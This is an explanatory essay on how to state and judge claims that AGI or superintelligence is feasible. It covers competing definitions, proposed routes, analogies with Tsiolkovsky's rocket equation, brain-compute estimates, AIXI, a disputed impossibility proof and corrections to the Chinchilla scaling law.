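# How to build and judge a case that advanced AI is feasible

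## What a feasibility claim says and which routes are proposed

A feasibility claim about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that people can reach a stated capability by a stated route, with or without a date. The capability is usually AI that matches humans across most mental work, or AI that far exceeds them. A route is a proposed technical way to get there from present systems, such as larger training runs or AI systems that help to build their successors. Company heads, government advisers, academics and critics of the industry all make such claims, and they draw opposite conclusions from much the same technical record. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because people use one word for several capabilities or treat evidence for a modest claim as support for a bold one.

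### How developers build and run a current model

Most claims start from the large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images and sound) and produces text. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Developers first pretrain the network on a vast body of mostly human writing, cut into tokens, which are pieces of roughly a word or less. The network takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the token that came next in the text, the error is −log p, which is 0 for p = 1, about 0.7 for p = 0.5 and about 4.6 for p = 0.01. A training algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then does the same for the next stretch, over trillions of tokens. The network learns as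 much grammar and chemistry as helps it predict text, without anyone programming them in.

A pretrained network is good at continuing documents, which is of limited use to someone who needs an answer or a working program. Developers therefore add post-training. They show the network examples of instructions with good responses, then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt (for example, by whether a program passes its tests or a rater prefers the reply), and the training algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, that over the past year these later stages have begun to match or overtake pretraining in compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training or running a model takes.

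The model's parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns in a conversation lasts only while the text remains in its input or in a file it can read again.

Users can still get better results from the fixed model by using more computation while it answers. The model may write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its reply, or produce many candidate replies from which a checking program picks one. Developers also connect it to tools such as web search or a code interpreter through surrounding software called a harness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The paper still recommends testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings secret and its parts may be hard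 to separate.

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad, though not complete, consensus that this recipe, as it stands, falls short of human-level AI. The missing ingredients they list include learning that continues after release, much longer working memory and reliable decisions in interactive settings. Large research groups are trying to add all three.

### What counts as AGI, and as superintelligence

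On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Marcus had a point about the definitions, since nobody can check Huang's claim without a definition of AGI.

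AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and to Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. A usable general sense is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as a capable human. "Most", "cognitive work" and "capable human" all need filling in, and people fill them in differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions in current use. (Their report comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and they disclose that language models drafted most of its text, which human researchers then checked and revised.)

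One of the eight is economic. OpenAI's charter describes systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another is psychometric, meaning it borrows from tests of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

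| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A score of zero for storing new memories is expected for a model whose parameters stay fixed. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for the same two models, so the 57% describes a 2025 system and can't be used to judge the strongest models of late 2026.

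Adding up the ten ability scores is contestable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets a high score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, which sounds nearly finished, although it could not remember a new colleague's name the next day. The same system would score zero with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root.

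A system that stores no memories of its own, but keeps such good files that it can do most office jobs, could meet the economic definition. It would fail the psychometric one, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying abilities and exclude workarounds. A system could also meet the psychometric definition but fail the economic one. A score of 100 would make it equal to a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults could not immediately do a surgeon's or a tax lawyer's job. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score covers neither specialised economic know-how nor the likely pace of automation.

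*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar comparison using a deliberately strong claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition, DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, and a definition based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition because there was not enough evidence that the systems replace workers. The comparison is useful for showing how much the verdict depends on the definition. The individual verdicts are less certain, because a single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and they may not hold for newer models, because the sources date from 2024 and 2025.

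Three DeepMind papers, all co-authored by Legg, compare AI with different groups of people. The first sets out a scale of levels based on skilled people. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI on this scale beats half of them and an "expert" one beats 90%. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, and equate that with "competent" on the earlier scale. Such differences also affect forecasts. Changing a survey's wording from machines that outdo humans at every task to the full automation of labour moved the median date by 69 years.

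Definitions of superintelligence also differ. On DeepMind's scale, a system is superintelligent if it outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues compare artificial superintelligence (ASI) with organisations instead. It must outperform, on virtually all tasks, hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. A system slightly better than the best individual in every field would meet DeepMind's older definition but fall far short of the newer one.

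### The proposed routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, and an older literature adds a fifth.

- Scaling means that developers train larger models on more data with more compute, and spend more compute on each answer. Performance has often improved along fairly regular curves as they did so. The main uncertainty is how far further growth will turn into new capabilities.
- A new paradigm would replace part of the present recipe, for instance with a different network design, a different training procedure or brain-like hardware. Genewein and colleagues separate this from evolutions of the current recipe, such as models that keep learning after release. They consider true shifts close to impossible to predict.
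- Collectives of agents divide up work among many AI systems, under central direction as in a firm or through prices as in a market, and the group achieves what no member could. Today's collectives gain mostly from working in parallel. Whether near-identical copies of one model can also gain from specialising is an open question.
- Recursive improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The help may consist of better code and chip designs, better training data, or a better division of labour among agents. The loop could accelerate, or it could fade as each further gain costs more effort.
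- Brain emulation appears among the paths that the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Technicians would scan a human brain in fine detail, turn the scans into a model of its cells and connections, and run that model on a computer. They would not need to understand why the brain is intelligent, only how its parts behave.

DeepMind's four routes lead from AGI to superintelligence. People propose the same four for getting from present systems to AGI, but an argument about one stage may not hold for the other. For example, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. They may well be right, but that is no reason to expect scaling to produce the first human-level system.

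The routes can also be pursued in parallel, and progress on one can speed up another. Someone can therefore reasonably doubt each route and still expect at least one to succeed. It is a problem, however, when a claimant names no route and instead switches to new paradigms when data runs short, then to recursive improvement when new paradigms fail to appear. Someone who relies on several routes should give each a probability and say how much the failure of one would lower the probability of the others.

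### Four strengths of claim

"It can be done" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest feasibility claim is that no known law forbids the capability. For human-level intelligence the evidence is easy to find, since human brains exist and obey physics. For anything beyond that, the capability has to be compared with known limits. Genewein and colleagues collect such limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing information, and problems that no algorithm can solve. They add that these limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is achievable. A capability can pass this test even if nobody knows how to build it.

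A stronger claim is that a specified design would work. Supporting it requires a description detailed enough for others to analyse, along with tests or established theory for each part and for how the parts interact. The clearest example in the theory of AI is AIXI, a mathematical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans accordingly. It was invented by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. No agent has a higher expected score averaged over all computable tasks, if simpler tasks count for more. AIXI itself is not computable, but programs that approximate it exist and are guaranteed to improve with more compute. The brute-force versions need explosively growing compute for each steady step in intelligence.

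Those programs show why the claim that foreseeable resources suffice is a separate one, since a sound design can still need a trillion times the resources available. The evidence for this claim is a budget that compares the compute, data, energy, money and skilled labour the design needs with what the world can plausibly supply, with error bars on both.

The boldest claim is that advanced AI will be built by a given date, with a stated probability. Besides the budget, this claim needs rates of progress, an account of what could interrupt them, and a record of how well the forecaster's method has performed. It also depends on human choices, because investors may withdraw and governments may impose a slowdown, though neither would affect whether a design works.

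Many forecasters give a date without having a design. They extend a trend and assume that engineers will find whatever design is needed to continue it, as they have so far. This argument is legitimate, but it leaves the second claim unproved. Establishing a lower-level claim also does not establish the ones above it, so an argument from physics gives no support to a date.

For sceptics, the order of difficulty is reversed. They need only a modest case to deny that AGI will arrive by 2030, but they need something close to an impossibility proof to deny that any computer could ever reach it. A critic who shows that current models learn poorly after release has given only a reason to expect delay on one route.

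### Capability, deployment and effects

Two people can agree on the definition, the route and the strength of a claim and still mean different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is the existence of a capability, when some system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is operational deployment, when widely used products or workflows include it. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

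It is uncertain how long the gaps last. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and with the possibility that very capable AI would help with its own deployment. The two cases are partly compatible because a count of users measures how fast a product spreads, whereas the electrification figure measures how long factories took to benefit from electricity, which required much more than buying motors.

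Effects on society can also grow without any model becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four a year. If that continued, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years (4⁶ is 4,096). Other capabilities matter before anyone deploys them. A system that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if its developer doesn't plan to sell it.

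### Turning a vague sentence into a claim

Take "superintelligence is close". It has no definition, route, stage, date or probability, so its author can call almost any future a success. The definition is the hardest part to repair. Nobody can hire 30,000 experts, confine them to the technology of 2010 and wait ten years, so a test needs a stand-in. Problems that large research communities have already failed to solve can serve, because there the human half of the experiment has taken place. One possible rewriting, with numbers chosen only for illustration, is this:

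> There is a 25% probability that, by the end of 2032, at least one developer will have an AI system that solves 15 of 20 open research problems within a year, with no human contribution to the solutions. An independent panel will choose the problems in 2027 from ten different fields. Thousands of specialists will have tried and failed to solve each problem for at least ten years, and none of the problems will need experiments that last longer than the test. Developers will arrive at this system mainly by using AI to do AI research.

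A feasibility claim is about whether a capability exists, so neither a product launch nor a jump in economic growth would settle it. Solving research problems that humans have failed to solve is an imperfect test of that capability. These problems are harder than average, so a system could fail the test and still outperform human organisations at most of what they do. A system could also pass and then do badly at something outside research, such as running a company.

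Evidence can count against the claim well before 2032 because the claim specifies a route. If by 2029 AI systems do most of the research work at the leading developers, but their models improve no faster than before, the stated reason for the forecast would be seriously in doubt, even though superintelligence might still arrive another way. If no superintelligent system exists by the 2032 deadline, that wouldn't refute the 25% forecast, which gave that outcome a 75% chance, but the forecast can still be scored. A common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. If the system doesn't appear by the deadline, the 25% forecast scores 0.06 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81. If it does, they score 0.56 and 0.01.

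## Showing that a route is possible in principle

The two weakest feasibility claims are that no physical law forbids a capability and that a specified design would work. An analyst can support both on paper before anyone can build the technology. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to what people will choose to do and when. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* (2010) distinguishes it from ordinary design work because it ends in knowledge of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than in a product.

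### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Drexler's model case is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses the same example. Tsiolkovsky's equation is short:

> speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (starting mass ÷ final mass)

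When a rocket throws a small part of its mass backwards, it gains speed equal to the exhaust speed times the fraction of its current mass that it threw away. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each later kilogram adds more speed. Adding up all the small gains produces the natural logarithm (ln), so every further gain equal to the exhaust speed multiplies the starting mass needed by about 2.7.

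Escaping the Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Air resistance and the fuel a rocket burns to hold itself up add very roughly 2 more, for a total of about 13. Using round figures for modern exhaust speeds, the equation gives the following starting mass for every tonne that escapes.

| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Starting mass without losses | Starting mass with losses |
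|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 1 km/s | 73,000 tonnes | 440,000 tonnes |
| Modern solid fuel | 2.5 km/s | 88 tonnes | 180 tonnes |
| Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 13 tonnes | 19 tonnes |

A liquid-fuel rocket that needs nineteen tonnes for each final tonne is a hard engineering problem, because the final tonne has to include the engines and empty tanks. For the same final tonne, a gunpowder rocket would need to weigh as much as a loaded supertanker. A 20% error in either fuel's exhaust speed would not change which one is feasible in principle, so someone in 1903 could accept liquid fuel and reject gunpowder without having flown anything.

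Tsiolkovsky's equation correctly ruled out gunpowder, but it did not rule out solid fuels that nobody had yet made. Chemists later developed solid fuels with much higher exhaust speeds, and multistage rockets have reached orbit on solid fuel alone. The positive result also left open whether engineers could cool the combustion chamber or steer the rocket. By Epoch AI's count, 41 years passed before a rocket reached space.

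Epoch AI's other example of success is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for three satellites in fixed positions above the equator that would relay radio, television and telephone signals, made about 19 years before the first such satellite. The essay concedes that it picked both examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were included. This is a serious objection to trusting the method on its reputation. People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets flew, and nobody can calculate a success rate from successes alone. The objection has less force against a particular analysis whose steps a reader can check. For example, the rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum, regardless of how many other visionaries of 1903 were wrong.

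Drexler's own main project shows how hard the checking can be. He has argued for decades that factories built from molecular machines could assemble products atom by atom. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists among his claims computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt and production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10⁴ seconds, which is less than three hours. More than thirty years after his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), nobody has built such a factory. That doesn't refute him, because he claimed only that it was physically possible, and he wrote that the path would not be short. But chemists disputed the possibility too. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that the machines would have to resemble enzymes and could work only in water, and Drexler replied that enzymes also work in organic solvents. A molecular factory is harder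 to check than a rocket, whose speed depends on two quantities, because the factory depends on the error rates and speeds of many reactions that nobody has run. Drexler's standard of proof also varied. His popular book *Engines of Creation* covered a wider range of possibilities than *Nanosystems* and held them to a less conservative standard, according to conversation notes from Open Philanthropy (2015).

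Epoch AI wants researchers to apply exploratory engineering to what advanced AI could build. They would define one technology precisely, assume a certain number of AI workers with stated abilities, speed and physical equipment, and estimate how long those workers would need to develop it. The assumptions can be deliberately modest, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Failure at the expert level would not rule a technology out, since smarter AIs might still be able to develop it.

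It is harder to do the same for AI itself. Tsiolkovsky could use a tested law, the rocket equation, to calculate a rocket's speed from its fuel, but no established law predicts the range of tasks a network will master from its design and compute. Most arguments that human-level AI is possible in principle are therefore indirect, starting from something that already has the capability, from the process that produced it, or from a mathematical ideal.

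### The human brain as proof that it can be done

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. If its physical processes are enough for general intelligence, then at least one arrangement of matter is generally intelligent, and no law of nature rules out building another arrangement that is too.

Extending this argument to computers requires assuming that they can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. They could if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Genewein and colleagues call this a widely accepted conjecture but note that it has opponents. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, the argument is weaker for ordinary computers but still holds for machines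 in general, because engineers could in principle build devices that use the same physics.

The existence of brains shows that advanced AI is possible in principle, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Most of the practical questions remain open, including how to build such a system, what it would cost and when it could be done. People may never understand intelligence well enough to reproduce it.

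The brain also doesn't show that intelligence above the human level is possible. Genewein and colleagues argue separately that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together. They base this on known properties of digital systems. Operators can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and pass experience between copies at high bandwidth.

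### Comparing a lifetime of brain activity with a training run

The brain can also give a rough idea of how much hardware is enough. In a 2020 report on the computing power needed to match the brain, Joseph Carlsmith tried several methods, including one that counts the signals crossing synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and on average a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying the low figures together gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high figures gives 10¹⁷.

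Thirty-two years of brain activity, or about a billion seconds, comes to between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest published estimate for training a single AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times the top of that range and 50,000 times the bottom.

If the range is about right, developers can already perform as much arithmetic as a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. A sceptic who accepts the range can no longer argue that computers aren't powerful enough. But the range is uncertain. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software. He thought it unlikely, with a probability below 10%, that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. At that rate, the same 32 years would require 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the largest estimated run. A count of arithmetic operations also leaves out the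 time and energy computers need to move data between memory and processor, which often limit their performance.

The brain comparison doesn't show how to write the software, and it may even be evidence against the current kind. Suppose developers spend more compute on a model than a brain uses in 32 years, and the model still can't learn a new job as a person does. Then their methods either use compute less efficiently than the brain does or use it for something else. More compute might make up for the inefficiency, but the comparison can't show how much more. Using the figures to forecast a date, as the biological anchors forecast did with a more elaborate model, also requires assumptions about how quickly software improves.

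Counting only a single lifetime also makes the brain look more efficient at learning than it is. A newborn's brain is already wired in ways that help it to learn language, recognise faces and control a body. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find that wiring, and the figure of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP leaves out all of that search.

### The argument from evolution

Another argument for feasibility starts from how human intelligence arose. Evolution produced it through variation and selection, without foresight. Engineers can run a similar process on computers, and they can also plan ahead and discard bad designs early. They should therefore be able to produce comparable intelligence.

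The argument from evolution describes a procedure that someone could follow, which the existence of brains alone does not, but the procedure would take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose that 10²⁵ nerve cells are alive at any one time, that a very simple model of a cell takes 1,000 FLOP per second, and that the search lasts a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 600,000 trillion times the largest estimated training run. Nobody can simply run evolution again, so engineers would need to reduce the computation enormously. Some large reductions are plausible, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and most selection was for other traits, such as digestion and resistance to disease. How large the reductions could be is an open question.

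An observation selection effect limits what we can learn from the fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Imagine two very large universes. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on one in a thousand planets that have life. In the other, it evolves on only one in 10²⁰. In both universes, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. They are certain to observe this in either case, so they can't use it to work out which universe they are in. If ours is the second universe, engineers who copied evolution faithfully might have to simulate the history of 10²⁰ planets before one of them produced intelligence.

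Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The first universe has far more observers, so this view strongly favours easy evolution. On a rival view, people should reason as if they were picked at random from only the observers who actually exist, and the evidence can then be neutral between the two universes. The evolutionary argument should not rest on one side of this dispute.

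Other animals provide better evidence. Octopuses and crows solve complicated problems, and their lineages separated from ours long before any of the three had large brains. Observers could live on a planet without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that such animals exist. Intelligence of that kind apparently doesn't require unusual luck once simple nervous systems exist. This evidence doesn't show how likely the earlier steps were, such as the origin of complex cells, because all these animals inherited the results from a common ancestor. It also doesn't show how likely the last step was, because no other lineage has developed anything like human language and science.

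However lucky evolution was, brains exist now, and engineers can study them instead of repeating the search. The selection effect therefore undermines the inference that a blind search would find intelligence with a reasonable amount of computation, but not the argument from the brain.

### AIXI and what an ideal can establish

Some theorists start instead with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI chooses an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then chooses again. Its environment is unknown, so it treats every computer program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis. Before any evidence arrives, a program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight, which is a precise version of the advice to prefer simple explanations.

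Each observation lowers the weight of programs that predicted it badly and raises the weight of the others. AIXI then calculates the total reward that each possible plan would bring under each program, averages these totals by weight, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action already has a high expected reward if it would reveal which program is the true one and that knowledge would lead to higher rewards later.

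Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of

> 2⁻ᴷ × the agent's expected reward in that environment

where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. AIXI is unbeatable only on this total, and a specialised agent can still beat it at chess or at any other particular task.

No computer can run AIXI, because predicting the next observation exactly requires adding up the weights of all programs that fit everything seen so far. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. A real computer can get closer to the right sum by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how much weight the unfinished ones will still add. AIXI's planning is also infeasible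 in practice, because with ten possible actions per step there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred actions.

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine. They still think it gives some support to present methods. Training a very large network to predict varied data can, in principle, approximate AIXI's ideal predictor, and other work suggests that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does. Developers would then add planning. They conclude that the current approach might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive.

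That assessment is fair because "in principle" here means with sufficiently large networks, enough suitable data and training that finds the best solution. A guarantee of eventual success doesn't limit the resources required. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that one tonne needs 19 tonnes with one fuel and 440,000 tonnes with another. AIXI provides no comparable figure for any system that a developer could train.

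### Testing a proof of impossibility

Arguments against feasibility need the same scrutiny. The most ambitious recent one is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they grant everything the existence of brains is meant to prove. But they deny that anyone can produce a human-like mind in practice by learning from data, and offer a mathematical proof.

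They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source called D. The examples are free of errors and bias, and each pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, to look for a program below some maximum length. The program only has to do slightly better than random guessing, which would succeed 5% of the time if 5 out of 100 possible behaviours were human-like in a typical situation. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, so long as its chance of success is not negligible.

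The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver draws examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must decide which. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this is intractable, meaning that the effort grows explosively with the size of the puzzle (on the standard assumption that a large family of problems, called NP-hard, has no efficient solution). Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The program would predict well only in the first case, so her method would solve a puzzle that has no efficient solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI systems built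 in the near future are "decoys" that only appear human-like.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in how the proof defines D. D contains human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but the proof lets it be any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources behave like encryption, scrambling the answers so thoroughly that no learner could find the pattern. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn from every possible source, which has long been known, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

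To support this, he replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and the mathematics does not change. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is on average lighter or darker than mid-grey. Since computers learn both tasks, the proof cannot establish what it claims to. A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter, because those cases have structure. For example, chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have regular patterns at many scales.

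A repaired proof would need either a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, or some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can encrypt a message by hand, for example, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But hiding the key makes the task trivially impossible, and learning may become easier if the data include the steps people write down as they work. The proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that help a learner find some patterns faster than others. Children learn to behave like humans from only a few years of examples, presumably because they are born with suitable biases. Nobody has proved whether engineers can find suitable biases for a machine.

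Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their position. When *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published a later article of theirs, Radboud University quoted the claim that research based on AI models will never adequately replace "understanding and replicating human thought".

Part of their case holds up without the theorem. They set out to refute the claim that AGI is inevitable, and they are right that anyone who makes that claim needs an argument that a workable procedure exists. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that one exists, and he does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible.

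Even if the theorem were repaired, it would cover less than its role in the debate suggests, because Dr. Ingenia's program has to choose what a human would choose. AGI, in the sense of AI that does most cognitive work as well as a capable person, doesn't have to match human choices. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code that passes tests can succeed with a program that no human would have written.

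## Checking whether scaling can continue

A scaling law is a formula that relates a language model's prediction error to the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. It is the nearest thing AI has to a rocket equation, and it gives scaling better numerical support than any other route to advanced AI has. But it doesn't predict what abilities a model will have or whether developers can keep paying for larger training runs.

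### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text at DeepMind. They fitted this formula to the final errors:

> L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's average error per token, the −log p from pretraining. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can always guess the next word. A/Nᵅ is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra error from limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs, so they hold only for the kind of network and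 text used in those runs.

With the best current values for those runs (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366), each doubling of the model's size (N) cuts the size term by about 21%, and each doubling of the text (D) cuts the data term by about 22%. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. Halving both terms therefore takes about fifty times the compute.

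Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, used about the same compute and divided it differently.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The formula correctly favours Chinchilla, but the difference of 0.03 can't be used to predict exam results, because nothing in the formula refers to exams or their subjects. On exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Professional-style forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. Yet Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics.

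### How a good fit misled developers

Hoffmann and colleagues were correcting an earlier scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found smooth trends, some spanning more than seven factors of ten, and concluded that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. Under their exponents (0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data), a developer with a thousand times the compute would make the model about 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times as much text. Developers followed this approach with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing (530 billion), training each on only about 300 billion tokens.

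Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, so a thousand times the compute calls for about 32 times as much of each. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far the training algorithm shifts the parameters at each step and which developers normally shrink over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so a model they measured partway through was still taking large steps and looked worse than a model whose steps had already shrunk. This made short training runs, and so small amounts of text, look less useful than they were. Many of their models also had under 100 million parameters. The smooth trend they found was real, but developers who followed the advice they drew from it wasted much of the compute in several of the largest training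 runs of the time.

The correction also contained an error. Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods to find the best balance, and only the third used the formula above. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched these points poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Justifying the small published uncertainty would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. One of that team's lead researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped before finding the best values because it averaged errors instead of adding them up.

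The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that this ratio holds under various changes to the analysis. But the error would have mattered in a long projection. For a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the faulty constants imply about 4,000 trillion tokens, compared with about 1,000 trillion for the corrected ones.

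Extrapolation is risky even with a sound fit. In one collection of training runs analysed in *Skaling* (2026), the same formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in error, but its predictions were off by about three times as much on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs inside it. The rocket equation holds for rockets of any size, but no accepted theory predicts where the scaling pattern should end. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the error follows a power law at all.

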